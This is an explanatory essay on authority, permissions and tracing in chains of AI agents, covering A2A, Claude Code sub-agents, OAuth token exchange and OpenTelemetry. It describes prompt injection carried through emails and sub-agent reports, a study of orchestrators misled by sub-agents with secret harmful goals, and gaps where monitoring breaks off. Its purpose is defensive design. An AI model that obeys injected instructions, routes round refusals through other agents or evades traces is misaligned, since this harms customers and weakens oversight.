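Google presented A2A as an alternative to treating agents as tools. The first design principle in *Announcing the Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* is that the protocol should let agents collaborate in unstructured ways and not limit them to the role of a tool. A year later, in *How A2A is building a world of collaborative agents*, Google argued that treating an agent like an API, a fixed interface through which programs call each other, severely limits its potential.

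The argument is most convincing for tasks whose requirements become clear only during the work. *Agents are not tools* describes a user who wants to spend five days in London in July for under $4,000. A planning agent has to divide the budget among flights, a hotel and perhaps a car, so it needs to know which part of London the user prefers and whether they want a car there. The user may also change the goal halfway through. A developer could put these questions in a tool's error messages or output, but the post argues that the tool would then be a participant in solving the problem. A failed tool call also does not resume, since the next call begins a new action. Even in this example, the agents use ordinary tools to search for and book flights.

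Many exchanges between agents are much simpler. A2A allows a remote agent to answer a simple request with a direct message and create no task, as when the orchestrator asks a billing agent for the date of the last invoice. The protocol's supporters also accept that some agents can act as tools. Jones and Blount, like the A2A Project, suggest that an agent could offer a simple skill through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. Even *Agents are not tools* makes an exception for such cases.

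Tools can also behave almost like agents. A refund function may return an error that lists the missing details, and the caller can then supply them and try again. To the caller, this looks much like answering a peer's question. The difference is whether the other side has kept any unfinished work, but this doesn't always separate tools from agents, because a function may save a half-completed form and an agent may keep nothing between messages.

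Microsoft bases its advice on who runs the agents. It considers calling agents as tools simpler when one team maintains them all within the same process. A2A becomes useful when a call crosses from one process, service or organisation to another, although each call then adds the delay of a network request. Google's argument concerns what an interface can express, so it is compatible with this advice. Two agents in the same company may need a long negotiation, and a one-line question to another company still needs credentials. A developer therefore has to decide separately how much conversation a task needs and whether it crosses an organisational boundary.

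### Cases between tool and peer

Anthropic's *Run agents in parallel* bases the choice among Claude Code's arrangements on who coordinates the work, whether the workers need to talk to each other, and whether they work on the same files. The coordinator can be a script instead of an agent, in which case the script holds the plan and runs many sub-agents. Existing systems combine features of tools and peers in several ways.

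A resumed sub-agent is one case in between, because it keeps its history as a peer would but still reports to another agent. According to Anthropic, a sub-agent with the messaging tool can also resume other agents, and in an interactive session the resumed agent normally reports to the sub-agent that contacted it. A refund agent could therefore ask the billing agent to recheck an amount, and the orchestrator might learn of this only if the refund agent mentioned it.

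If a session starts with agent teams enabled, Claude can name its sub-agents, which makes it easier for them to contact each other. Each new sub-agent that has the messaging tool then starts with a list of the main conversation and all other named agents, and can message any of them. The list does not update, so it omits agents named later. If a name passes to a newer agent after a sender has used it, Claude Code rejects the sender's next message to that name and reports which agent now has it.

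In an interactive Claude Code session with teams enabled, giving a sub-agent a name usually turns it into a teammate. Anthropic says Claude may decide to name a sub-agent so that it can message that agent later, and Claude Code does not ask the user to confirm the launch. A user who expected one delegated task can therefore end up with a team. Sub-agents and teammates appear in the same panel, so the panel alone does not show which one Claude has started. In a non-interactive session, the same named agent runs as an ordinary sub-agent.

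Agents can also exchange messages when neither launched the other. With Claude Code's cross-session messaging, Claude can list the user's other sessions and send them messages, whether they run on the same computer, on another computer or in the cloud. Each session has its own conversation with the user, and no orchestrator has to combine their work.

A remote agent can look like a tool to the orchestrator that calls it. Some toolkits wrap an A2A agent in a function that the orchestrator calls like any other, and Microsoft lets developers replace a local agent with a remote one without changing the code that calls it. When the orchestrator waits on an A2A call, the call can return because the task has finished or because the remote agent needs more information. A wrapper that passes on only the text may give the orchestrator a question where it expects a result. If the wrapper also drops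 the task identifier, the orchestrator cannot answer the question within the same task and has to start a new one.

The table compares these cases. Its Claude Code entries assume an interactive session, except the entry for the named sub-agent, because a named sub-agent would usually become a teammate in an interactive session.

| Case | Who answers the user | Does control return to the caller? | Who can address the agent | Does it keep state? | Who owns it | What its caller can see |
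|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-agent called once | Its caller | Yes, with a report | Its caller; in Claude Code, also the user | Not for the next new call | Usually the caller's owner | The report |
| Resumed sub-agent | The orchestrator | Yes, to the agent that resumed it | Agents that have its identifier, and the user | Yes, its full history | The caller's owner | A report from each run it started |
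| Named sub-agent with a list of siblings | Its caller | Yes, with a report | Agents that have its name and the messaging tool | Yes, if an agent resumes it | The caller's owner | The report and messages sent to the caller |
| Claude Code teammate | Usually the lead | The lead keeps running and gets a final answer | The lead, other teammates and the user | Yes, during the session | The lead's owner | The final answer, its messages to the lead and any shared task list |
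| Agent that receives a handoff | The agent itself | Only through another handoff | The user | Yes, during the conversation | Usually the sender's owner | Nothing further, unless the conversation returns |
| Separate sessions that exchange messages | Each session answers in its own conversation | Neither session is the other's caller | The user and the user's other sessions | Yes | The same user | Only the messages it receives |
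| Remote A2A agent | Usually its caller | When the task ends or pauses, by default | Clients with the right credentials | Yes, for each task | Often another organisation | The card, task states, messages and artifacts |
| Remote A2A agent behind a tool | Its caller | Yes, though the task may only have paused | The caller through the tool, and other clients directly | Yes, but the wrapper may lose the identifier | Often another organisation | Whatever the wrapper passes on |

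These properties vary independently, so an agent can resemble a peer in one respect and a tool in another. A Claude Code teammate can message any other teammate, yet the user can read its transcript. An orchestrator can call a remote agent through a tool as if it were a simple function, but the company that depends on the agent may have no access to its work. How an agent appears to its caller is therefore a poor guide to how closely people can inspect it. Ownership is a better guide, because a company can usually arrange to inspect the agents it runs.

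## Authority and permissions along the chain

An agent reads its developer's instructions, messages from users or other agents, and the results of its own tool calls, and it has to work out which of these to obey. For example, the refund agent should act on "refund $40 to this card" when the orchestrator sends it, but the orchestrator should not act on the same words in an invoice. An agent's tools and credentials determine what it can do once it decides to act, and they need their own limits.

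### Whose words count as instructions

A principal is a person or system whose instructions an agent is meant to follow. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, recognises three kinds: Anthropic itself, operators (businesses and developers that build products on Claude) and users. Claude should usually trust Anthropic most and users least. A party's standing depends on its role in the conversation, not on whether it is a person or a program, so another AI agent can be a principal.

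When Claude sends work to sub-agents, it acts as their operator, their user or both. Anthropic compares an operator to a manager whom an employee trusts, though not unconditionally. The employee follows reasonable instructions without asking for reasons, but gives less benefit of the doubt as the potential harm grows. A refund agent that runs on Claude should therefore accept "refund $40 to the card on file" without an explanation, but hesitate over "refund these 900 accounts to a single card". In Claude Code, a sub-agent treats messages from the agent that launched it as normal direction, including corrections partway through the task.

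A report that an agent sends back to its orchestrator has no authority to instruct it. Anthropic puts such reports in the same category as search results and shared documents, whose instructions Claude should treat as information. If the billing agent's report ends with "now refund $400", the orchestrator should treat this as a recommendation and decide what to do from the customer's request and the company's rules. The orchestrator can still accept the billing agent's figure, because Claude may reasonably trust the output of a well-established tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault.

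An orchestrator should not treat its sub-agents' reports as orders, because the authority in a chain comes from the user and the company at the top. The sub-agents at the bottom often read the most outside material, such as emails and web pages. If the orchestrator had to obey their reports, whoever wrote that material could indirectly direct the orchestrator.

Agents that represent someone else are not principals. In Anthropic's example, Claude negotiates for one person with an agent that represents another. Claude should be courteous to the other agent if it is courteous in return, but Claude doesn't have to follow its instructions and can become suspicious if it acts in bad faith. If the payment firm's refund agent asks for the customer's full purchase history, the orchestrator should weigh this as a request from an outside party.

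OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a "chain of command" for resolving conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that instructions can come from OpenAI, developers and users, each with a level of authority. Tool output has no authority. An agent called as a tool returns its report as tool output, so an orchestrator that follows the chain of command gives the report no authority.

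Anthropic's text addresses orchestrators and sub-agents by name, while OpenAI's rule on tool output depends on the message type, which the developer sets in code. Suppose the company connects the payment firm's agent to its orchestrator and passes on that agent's messages as user messages. The model would then have reason to give an outside agent the customer's authority, whereas the same messages would have no authority if delivered as tool results. This mistake is easier to make with peer agents than with sub-agents, because a sub-agent's reply to a tool call already has a place as a tool result.

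### Approvals passed on by another agent

Suppose the refund agent asks for approval to send a refund to a new card, and the orchestrator answers, "The customer has approved it." The customer has the authority to approve this, but the refund agent's only evidence of the approval is the orchestrator's message. The orchestrator may have misread the conversation or may be repeating a claim from another agent's report.

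Anthropic's constitution covers a comparable case, in which text in a user's message claims to come from the operator. Without verification, Claude should be wary of giving that text more trust than it gives the user. It can be less wary if the text asks for more caution, since it would accept that request from the user anyway. By the same reasoning, the refund agent can act on a relayed message that the customer wants to wait, but should try to confirm a relayed approval. The constitution also bars operators from granting users more trust than operators have themselves. Similarly, an orchestrator that cannot approve a payment does not gain the power to do so by passing on a message.

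Claude Code applies a stricter rule. According to Anthropic, only the permission system or the user's own messages can approve a pending permission request, and no agent's message can change a sub-agent's permission settings or standing rules. When one agent messages another, Claude Code tells the recipient that the message came from another Claude session, not from the user. Anthropic also says that an agent that is refused an action can't get around the refusal by asking a teammate to do it.

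Users can also run Claude Code in auto mode, in which a classifier (an automated check) reviews actions, replacing many requests for the user's approval. The classifier treats a relayed claim of approval as untrusted. It also reviews messages between agents and can block them before delivery.

*Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* objects that Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* hardly considers communication between agents. This is a little too strong, since the constitution does assign roles to orchestrators, sub-agents and outside agents, but only in a few paragraphs, and Anthropic expected to provide more detailed guidance later. In the preface to the online edition, Anthropic also warns that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match the document. For a payment, a permission system that refuses relayed approvals in code is therefore a better safeguard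 than a model trained to doubt them.

### Instructions hidden in reports

Prompt injection occurs when an agent reads text written to look like a legitimate instruction and obeys it. In a chain, this text can affect an agent that never read the original material. The billing agent might open an email on the customer's file that contains an instruction falsely attributed to the company. Even if the billing agent doesn't act on the instruction, it may repeat it in its report, perhaps as its own recommendation. In that case, the orchestrator receives a recommendation from an agent that the company built, with no sign that it came from a stranger's email.

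Claude Code adds a header to each report a sub-agent returns. The header identifies the text as sub-agent output and states that any instructions or claims of approval in the report come from the sub-agent and carry no authority from the user. A background sub-agent's report also arrives inside a notice marked as an automated event.

Before Claude reads a report, Claude Code scans it for text that imitates the software's own messages, such as the tag around its reminders to the model or the label that marks the start of a person's turn. Claude Code inserts a backslash into such text so that it reads as ordinary characters. It also adds a warning line at the top of a report that imitates one of these tags or mentions a setting for skipping permission checks.

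Anthropic says the scan does not judge whether the content is malicious, never removes or rewords anything, and does not replace restrictions on what a sub-agent can reach. If a report leads Claude to make a tool call, the call still has to pass the session's permission checks.

The header and the scan don't help much against a false statement. An attacker who wants a larger refund may only need to get a false figure into the billing agent's report, such as "The overcharge was $400." That sentence doesn't imitate a system message or give an order, and the orchestrator is supposed to use the facts in the report. Someone has to compare the figure with the invoices to find the error.

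TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that the model resists direct prompt injection better than before, but still recommends controls outside the model. Application code should check every tool call against the signed-in user's permissions. A person should approve payments, data exports, access changes and destructive operations. With these controls, a misleading report could still lead the orchestrator to request a refund, but a person would have to approve it before any money was released.

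### How labels affect an orchestrator's trust

An orchestrator with several sub-agents also has to decide which to believe. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, tested whether a sub-agent's name affects this decision. In one of their 30 scenarios, a user asks for more disk space, and the computer has a cleaning script that deletes every cache directory. The orchestrator cannot change files itself, so it has to choose among four sub-agents. One has a secret harmful goal, such as carrying out an attack or gaining authority, and the other three serve the user.

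The orchestrator sees a list of labeled sub-agents. Depending on the task, the labels show each sub-agent's model, its tier (a developer's most capable model or a cheaper one) or whether it belongs to the same model family as the orchestrator. The labels can be true or false, and some tasks hide them. The tasks also vary the harmful goal and how many sub-agents the orchestrator has to consult. These variations gave 1,890 tasks, which Mao and colleagues ran on 16 combinations of a model and a harness, keeping 27,826 valid runs. Another language model scored the runs, and its scores agreed reasonably well with experts' scores on a sample of 96.

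The family label had the largest effect. In the harness OpenCode, orchestrators obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks when the family labels were true and 74.6% when they were reversed. Reversed labels had a smaller effect on later steps, raising the share of tasks in which the harmful sub-agent received work from 62.3% to 77.7% and the share in which its response determined the action taken from 18.1% to 25.3%. False model names raised the share in which it received work from 64.2% to 79.1%. False tiers mainly made orchestrators consult the harmful sub-agent earlier, raising the share of tasks in which it was in the first call from 12.3% to 33.9%.

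Some of these differences may come from the models behind the labels. Mao and colleagues used four groups of models as sub-agents. Each scenario has 63 tasks, which is exactly the number of combinations of seven label settings, three harmful goals and three consultation rules, so the groups of models did not vary independently of those settings. In the paper's examples, the group changes along with the label. The results give good reason to think that labels matter, but the exact size of the effect is less certain.

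Orchestrators often kept relying on the harmful sub-agent after another sub-agent had contradicted it. Averaged over the 16 systems, they did so in 72.0% of the runs with such a contradiction, with a range from 48% to 100%. Mao and colleagues count 760 runs in which this happened, under 3% of the total. More often, the orchestrator received no contradiction at all. When it could choose how many sub-agents to consult, 73.2% of tasks produced no evidence against any response. Requiring it to consult all four lowered this to 48.8%.

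How often the systems made an independent check before acting depended heavily on the harness. They did so in 46.8% of tasks in OpenCode, 37.0% in Pi and 19.0% in OpenClaw. OpenClaw also passed the fewest safe responses back to the orchestrator, so the orchestrator had less to check against. When all four sub-agents replied and one contradicted another, the risk still spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator changed course before its first action, but in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. Corrections from a different model family were more effective than those from the same family.

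Mao and colleagues then tried three defences with MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator. One hid the labels, one proved the labels were genuine, and one forced a check before any file change. The table gives harm scores for the final state of the files, where higher is worse.

| Harness | No defence | Hidden labels | Verified labels | Check before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
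| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Mao and colleagues recommend hiding labels as the most consistent defence, because it improved 20 of 24 scores across the three harnesses. Most of those scores measure the quality of the responses and of the orchestrator's decisions. No defence reduced final harm in more than one harness, and verified labels increased it in all three, although only slightly in OpenClaw. Mao and colleagues' explanation is that proof of identity makes the label more credible without improving the sub-agent's advice. The signed agent cards in A2A may carry the same risk.

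### What each agent may do

A sound general rule is that permissions should only shrink as work moves down a chain. Let A₀ be everything that the user and the company have authorised for a request, and let L₁, L₂ and so on be the limits on each agent in turn. The permissions of agent number k for this request are then

Aₖ = Aₖ₋₁ ∩ Lₖ

where ∩ means the overlap between the two sets. An agent may do only what its caller could authorise and its own limits also allow. Suppose the company has authorised a refund of $40 on one account, and the refund agent can pay up to $500 on any account. The overlap is $40 on that one account.

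Claude Code follows part of this rule by default. A sub-agent inherits the main conversation's tools, except a few that Claude Code withholds. It also inherits the permission mode, which determines whether actions need the user's approval. A developer can narrow the tools by listing which to allow or which to remove. A rule that denies a command applies to both the main conversation and its sub-agents.

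For finer control, a developer can attach a hook, a script that runs before a tool call and can block it. Anthropic's example lets a sub-agent query a database but blocks any command that would change it. A similar script could block refunds above $100. But on macOS or Linux, the hook fails and blocks nothing if the script file lacks permission to run. If a sub-agent's definition comes from a project folder that the user has not marked as trusted, Claude Code still runs the sub-agent but skips its hooks. Anthropic also doesn't list hooks among the settings that carry over when a sub-agent's definition is used for a teammate. A company that relies on a refund limit should therefore enforce it in the payment system as well.

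A sub-agent can have more authority than its caller. A developer can connect it to outside tools that the main conversation does not have. It can also run in a looser permission mode. For example, a sub-agent defined to accept edits automatically can edit files without asking the user, even if the main conversation requires approval for each edit. Since version 2.1.267, Claude Code has not let a sub-agent use the mode that skips permission prompts unless the main conversation is already in that mode.

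These extra powers come from the developer who wrote the definition, not from the calling agent, so a person has authorised them. But the person running the session may not know about them, especially if someone else wrote the definition. For security reasons, Anthropic's Claude Code ignores any hooks, outside tool connections or permission modes in the sub-agent definitions of plugins, which are packages that users install.

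The opposite problem arises when the main conversation is in a permissive mode. If a Claude Code session accepts edits automatically, uses auto mode or skips prompts, its sub-agents do the same, even if their definitions set a stricter mode. A developer who wants to limit what a refund agent can do in such a session has to restrict its tools or add a rule that denies certain actions.

### Approvals that reach further than the request

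When a background sub-agent needs permission, Claude Code shows the request in the main session and names the sub-agent. The user can approve or refuse that one call, or choose an option that lasts for the rest of the session. An approval of the second kind also covers the main conversation. Someone who meant to trust the refund agent with one type of action may thus have given the same approval to every agent in the session that has the tool. The rule of shrinking permissions is meant to prevent a sub-agent's permission from spreading to the agents above and beside it.

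Permission requests can become tiresome in a team of agents because they all appear in the lead's session. Anthropic suggests approving common operations before launching teammates. This is sensible for reading files or running tests, but for refunds it would remove the step where a person sees the amount.

Teammates start in the lead's permission mode, unless that mode automatically refuses any action that would need a prompt. If the lead skips permission checks, every teammate does too. The user can change an individual teammate's mode after it starts but cannot set separate modes at launch, so a teammate may already have acted by the time the user restricts it.

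An approved plan in a team's record is not evidence that the lead or the user considered it. If the lead is in plan mode, a new teammate can only read until it has prepared a plan. It then asks the lead for approval, but Claude Code approves the plan as soon as the request arrives, without the lead reviewing it. The teammate can then begin work, although its edits and commands still go through the usual permission checks. A company that wants a real review would have to ask a person to read the plan before the work begins.

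### The refund agent as a confused deputy

Only the refund agent has the payment function, so a false instruction from the public cannot make the orchestrator pay anyone directly. But the orchestrator can still send the refund agent a payment request. If the refund agent accepts every well-formed request, withholding the payment function from the orchestrator provides very little protection.

Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem, after a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. Hardy described a compiler that had permission to write to a system file containing billing records. Users could tell the compiler where to save debugging information. One user gave the name of the billing file, and the compiler overwrote the records. It used its own permission to change a file that the user had no permission to change.

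The refund agent can make the same mistake. Suppose a customer writes, "I manage my neighbour's account too, so please refund their last three bills to my card." The customer has no right to that money. If the orchestrator accepts the claim and passes on the request, the refund agent calls the payment system with its own credentials. The payment system confirms that the refund agent may pay refunds and sends the money. Each component has stayed within its own permissions, yet the customer has received money they could not have obtained directly.

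Telling the refund agent to be careful helps only if it detects the problem, and it may never have seen the customer's message. It is more dependable for the payment system to check the customer's rights as well as the agent's. Because the customer has signed in, the application's code can attach their account to the payment request, as OpenAI advises for order numbers. A request to refund the neighbour's account would then fail even if the agents had accepted it.

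### Credentials that name both the user and the agent

When a request passes through several services, each service needs a reliable way to identify whose authority the request carries. Many services already use OAuth, a standard that lets an application act for someone without knowing their password. The application holds a token, a digital pass that specifies what its holder may do. If the orchestrator forwards the customer's token to the refund agent, the payment system cannot distinguish the agent from the customer, and the agent gets every permission in the token. If the refund agent uses only its own token, the request no longer identifies the customer.

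*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 extension to OAuth, allows a token to identify both a user and the agent acting for them. For a billing refund, the refund agent's application sends an authorisation server two tokens, one for the customer and one for the agent, and asks for permission to make the refund. If its policy allows this, the server issues a new token that names the customer as the subject and the refund agent as the actor. The company can limit this token to refunds on that customer's account and make it expire within minutes. The payment system can then refuse requests about other accounts, and its records show which agent acted and for whom.

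If the refund agent passes the work to another agent, the next token can name the new agent as the current actor and list the earlier ones after it. Under the standard, services base access decisions on the subject and the current actor and treat the earlier actors only as information, so a payment system that follows it would not refuse a refund merely because a suspicious agent appeared earlier in the chain. The standard also does not require each new token to carry narrower permissions than the last, so a company that wants this has to write it into the server's policy.

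South, Marro and colleagues (2025) adapted this approach to AI agents in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*. They propose separate tokens to identify the user and the agent, and a delegation token that records what the user has allowed the agent to do. They also suggest translating permissions that users express in ordinary language into structured rules that software can enforce and people can audit. This matters because a request like "sort out my bill" does not specify an account, an amount or a time limit. A language model could draft the rules, but the user would need to confirm them to prevent a misreading from becoming an official permission.

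In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published a concept paper on identity and authorisation for software and AI agents, and asked for comments on how existing standards could apply to them. Much of the technology already exists. It is harder to decide what an agent's permission should contain and to get separate organisations to honour it. If the payment firm's system checks only whether the company is a client and ignores the customer named in the token, the confused deputy problem remains.

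Even a narrow token can authorize a payment of the wrong amount. If the billing agent reports an overcharge of $400 instead of $40, the orchestrator may request a token for $400, and the request may pass the server's checks. The token would name the right customer and the right agent, but the payment would be ten times too large. To catch this, the server or the payment system would have to compare the amount with the disputed invoices before any money moves.

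## Recording what happened across the chain

When a refund is wrong, the company has to find where the mistake arose. The orchestrator, the billing agent and the refund agent each work in a separate context window, so none of their histories covers the whole case. Engineers had the same problem with large websites, where one click may run many programs. They developed distributed tracing to deal with it, and developers have since adapted the method to agents.

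### Traces, spans and parent pointers

A trace records one request, such as a customer's question about a bill, across every program that helped to answer it. It consists of spans, each of which records one step's name, its start and end times, and whether it succeeded. All the spans in a trace share a trace identifier, and each has its own identifier. Every span except the first also has a parent pointer, which gives the identifier of the step that caused it. The programs can send their spans separately and in any order, because monitoring software can use the pointers to rebuild the tree of steps.

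A program can add its spans to the right trace only if its caller passes on the identifier. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021), a standard from the organisation that develops standards for the web, sets out how to do this. The caller adds a line named "traceparent" to its web request, for example:

`00-4bf92f3577b34da6a3ce929d0e0e4736-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The four parts are the format version, the trace identifier, the identifier of the caller's current span, and a set of flags. Only one flag has a defined meaning so far: it indicates that the caller may have recorded the request.

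When the orchestrator calls a billing agent on another server, the billing agent's software copies the trace identifier into its own span and records the orchestrator's span as the parent. When the billing agent calls the invoice database, its software keeps the trace identifier but puts its own span's identifier in the third part of the line. The database's span therefore points to the billing agent's span, which points to the orchestrator's. If the line is missing or unreadable, the receiving program starts a new trace. The work continues as normal, but the company has two separate trees with no link between them.

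Many systems do not record every request. W3C warns that doing so adds prohibitive overhead under heavy load, and describes several ways to choose which requests to record. A system might record one trace in a hundred at random, or decide after a request finishes, based on its duration or outcome. The caller's flag about recording is only a recommendation, since the receiver may be busier than the caller or may not trust it.

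### Common names for agents' steps

W3C's standard covers the identifiers but not the contents of a span. Many developers follow the conventions of OpenTelemetry for the contents. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project whose shared names let one company's monitoring software read spans from another's. According to *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026), a guide from the database company Greptime, the project formed a group for generative AI in April 2024. The group started with calls to language models and later added agents and tools.

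OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines a span called "invoke_agent" for a call to an agent. The span records the agent's name, identifier and version when they are available, and shows whether the agent is remote or runs in the same process as its caller. The conventions recommend recording how many tokens the agent used and which model answered, which may not be the one the developer chose. In Claude Code, a sub-agent can switch to a fallback model when its own is unavailable, and Claude Code then adds a note about the switch at the top of the sub-agent's report.

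A separate span, "execute_tool", records a tool call. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* treats what the agent sent to the tool and what the tool returned as optional, along with the model's instructions, messages and outputs. It gives three reasons for leaving this content out by default: storage is expensive, regulations may restrict it, and the people who maintain a system may have no right to read its users' data.

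The conventions are still changing. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to their own repository in June 2026, and that as of August 21 they were still marked "Development" and had no official release. To avoid breaking existing software, OpenTelemetry tells toolmakers to keep using the older names unless a developer opts in to the new ones. Two agents in one chain may therefore record the same thing under different names. For example, version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, so a search for the new name would miss an agent whose software still uses the old one.

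The agent fields also identify the software but not the authority it acted under. TinyFish, in a commentary on the conventions, says a developer wants to know which version of an agent ran, while an auditor wants to know who authorised it, under what limits, and whether those limits held. A company that issues tokens naming both the customer and the refund agent could fill this gap by recording each token's reference number in the payment span. It should not record the token itself, because anyone who could read the log might then use it.

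### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools keep

Tracing is on by default in OpenAI's Agents SDK. OpenAI's *Integrations and observability* lists what a trace usually contains: model calls, tool calls with their outputs, handoffs, and guardrails (automatic checks on an agent's work). Unlike OpenTelemetry, the SDK records the content of model and function calls by default, but developers can turn this off. They can also send the records elsewhere by adding a processor, which is code that the SDK calls whenever a trace or span starts or ends.

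If the company's own code runs the billing agent and then the refund agent, each run can have a separate trace. The SDK lets the developer wrap several runs in one trace, which keeps the records of the customer's request together.

OpenAI also hosts agents on its own servers, and its *Tracing* describes a recorded session in which a main agent started two sub-agents. One ran a command and the other fetched documents. The turn took 97 seconds and produced 11 model responses and 10 tool calls. The sub-agents accounted for five of the responses, four of the tool calls and 49% of the 252,468 tokens, so a log of the main agent alone would have covered only about half the work.

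Live events can help someone stop a wrong refund. The hosted service builds a trace only after a turn ends, so a trace can only help explain the refund afterward. The right trace can also be hard to find, because the service's filter for listing sessions by agent matches only the main agent of each session. A company that wanted every session in which its refund agent had worked as a sub-agent would have to find them another way.

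Claude Code keeps each sub-agent's transcript in a separate file, named after the agent's identifier and stored in a folder for the session. In the main transcript, the delegation appears as a single row, such as "code-improver(Suggest code improvements)". When Claude Code replaces the older part of the main conversation with a summary, it leaves the sub-agents' files unchanged. A sub-agent's transcript may therefore remain available after the original request is no longer in the main agent's context.

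Anthropic also provides SubagentStart and SubagentStop events, which can trigger a developer's script when a sub-agent starts or finishes. Other events occur before and after each tool call, including calls inside sub-agents. A company could use these events to open and close spans in its own tracing system, or to copy a finished transcript to an archive.

### A refund of 4000

Suppose the company's invoice system stores amounts in cents, its payment function takes dollars, and nobody has set an upper limit on refunds. A customer has paid twice for one week of service, and the billing agent reports the overcharge of 4000 cents ($40) as "4000". The orchestrator passes that number to the refund agent, which pays $4,000.

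The table shows the trace with its content, leaving out the model calls for brevity.

| Span | Parent | Step | Recorded content | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Orchestrator runs | The customer asks why the bill went up and wants the overcharge back | Succeeded |
| 2 | 1 | Billing agent runs | Task: "Find the overcharge." Report: "One week charged twice. Overcharge: 4000" | Succeeded |
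| 3 | 2 | Tool call: fetch invoices | Result: duplicate charge of 4000, in cents | Succeeded |
| 4 | 1 | Refund agent runs | Task: "Refund 4000 to the card on file." Report: "Refund of 4000 paid" | Succeeded |
| 5 | 4 | Tool call: pay refund | Input: 4000, in dollars. Result: paid | Succeeded |

A log of the orchestrator alone would contain the customer's message and the tasks and reports in spans 2 and 4. The orchestrator received the number 4000, sent it on and got confirmation of it, and every step succeeded. An investigator with only this log couldn't tell whether the company owed $40 or $4,000. Even a bank statement showing a payment of $4,000 would seem to match the log.

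Spans 3 and 5 show that the invoice was in cents and the payment in dollars, and span 2 shows that the billing agent left the unit out of its report. On a day with hundreds of refunds, the parent pointers link this payment to this customer's invoice, so the investigator doesn't have to match them by time and amount.

The same tree would be far less useful under OpenTelemetry's defaults, because the column of recorded content would be empty. It would show only that two agents ran, each used one tool, and every step succeeded. An automatic alert for failed steps would not go off, because no step failed.

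Sampling could remove the trace of this refund. If the company recorded one request in a hundred at random, it would have a 99% chance of missing the refund. A system that waits until each request finishes and keeps only the slow or failed ones would probably discard the trace too. The company would do better to keep every trace that includes a payment.

### Where the record breaks off

The simplest gap occurs when the tracing software treats a sub-agent as an ordinary tool. It then records one "execute_tool" span for the refund agent, with a name, a duration and a status, but none of the agent's own steps, so the payment call and its unit are missing. To fill the gap, the software that runs the refund agent has to record the agent's steps and attach them to the caller's span.

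Greptime describes a similar break between agents and tools that use the Model Context Protocol. The agent's software and the tool's server produced separate traces with no shared identifier. OpenTelemetry added conventions for the protocol in version 1.39. The server's span now appears under the agent's if both sides pass on the trace identifier.

Background work is harder to fit into a tree, because a parent pointer represents each step as having a single cause and returning its result to that cause. In some Claude Code settings, a sub-agent can outlast the agent that launched it and report to the main conversation. The pointer would then lead to an agent that had already finished and never received the report. Resuming an agent can also make its place in the tree unclear. If the refund agent resumes the billing agent to recheck a figure, Claude Code starts a new run under the billing agent's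 old identifier. Software that groups steps by agent might place the new run under the orchestrator, although the refund agent requested it. Each run's record should therefore name the agent that requested it and the agent that received the result.

Peer agents can also exchange messages that no trace covers. In Claude Code, teammates and separate sessions can message each other, but each keeps its own transcript. An investigator who has only the lead's transcript may see that a teammate changed its conclusion, but not the message that persuaded it. Agents can also influence each other without messages, for instance when one edits a file that another later reads.

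One remedy is to watch the effects of the agents' work. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *Intelligent AI Delegation*, call this indirect monitoring and give the example of checking a shared file system or database for changes. They consider it less intrusive than asking an agent for updates but also less precise. In the billing case, the payment system's ledger would show the $4,000 even if every agent's trace were missing, but not how the agents arrived at that amount.

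A complete trace can still leave out the reason for a decision. Some model providers return only a summary of a model's reasoning, or none of it. OpenTelemetry has a field for the number of tokens a model used for reasoning, but a count would not explain why the refund agent took 4000 to mean dollars. Claude Code keeps a sub-agent's reasoning with its tool calls and results. This reasoning is useful evidence but not conclusive, because Tomašev and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning does not always match its internal state.

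The transcript also shows when a sub-agent began working from a summary of its own conversation. Claude Code logs each such event, along with the number of tokens before it (167,189 in Anthropic's example). An investigator can then tell whether an important message, such as a note that all amounts were in cents, came before the summary.

Claude Code deletes sub-agent transcripts after 30 days by default, so a customer who notices a wrong refund on the next monthly statement could complain after the transcript has been deleted. The company running the agents can lengthen the retention period or archive the files itself. A background sub-agent that finishes successfully disappears from the live display much sooner, leaving the panel at once and the task list after 30 seconds.

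If the refund agent belongs to a payment firm, the company's trace may end at the call to the firm, since the A2A protocol does not require an agent to reveal its internal work. W3C allows a service to start a new trace for requests from outside. The firm has good reason to do this, because an attacker could forge identifiers to make its records unusable, or ask it to record everything and run up its monitoring bill. Even if the firm continues the company's trace, its spans can stay in its own systems, and the shared identifier helps only if the firm agrees to look up those spans and hand them over. The company can fix most gaps in its own agents' traces with settings and storage, but it needs the firm's cooperation to fill this one.

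### Signed reports from one agent about the next

The chain may continue beyond the payment firm if, for example, the firm's refund agent sends each case to a fraud-checking agent at a third company. The first company has a contract with the payment firm but not with the third company, so it has no right to monitor the fraud-checking agent. The payment firm may not want to reveal its supplier, and each pair of companies may have agreed on a different level of monitoring.

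Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a way round this in February 2026. Each agent monitors the agent directly below it and reports upwards. The refund agent would watch the fraud checker and write a short summary of its performance, which might include whether it completed the task, a quality score and the computing resources it used. The refund agent would then sign the summary cryptographically and include it in its next update to the orchestrator. The orchestrator would monitor how well the refund agent does this, rather than monitoring the fraud checker itself. They call this transitive accountability via attestation, where an attestation is a signed statement that something is true.

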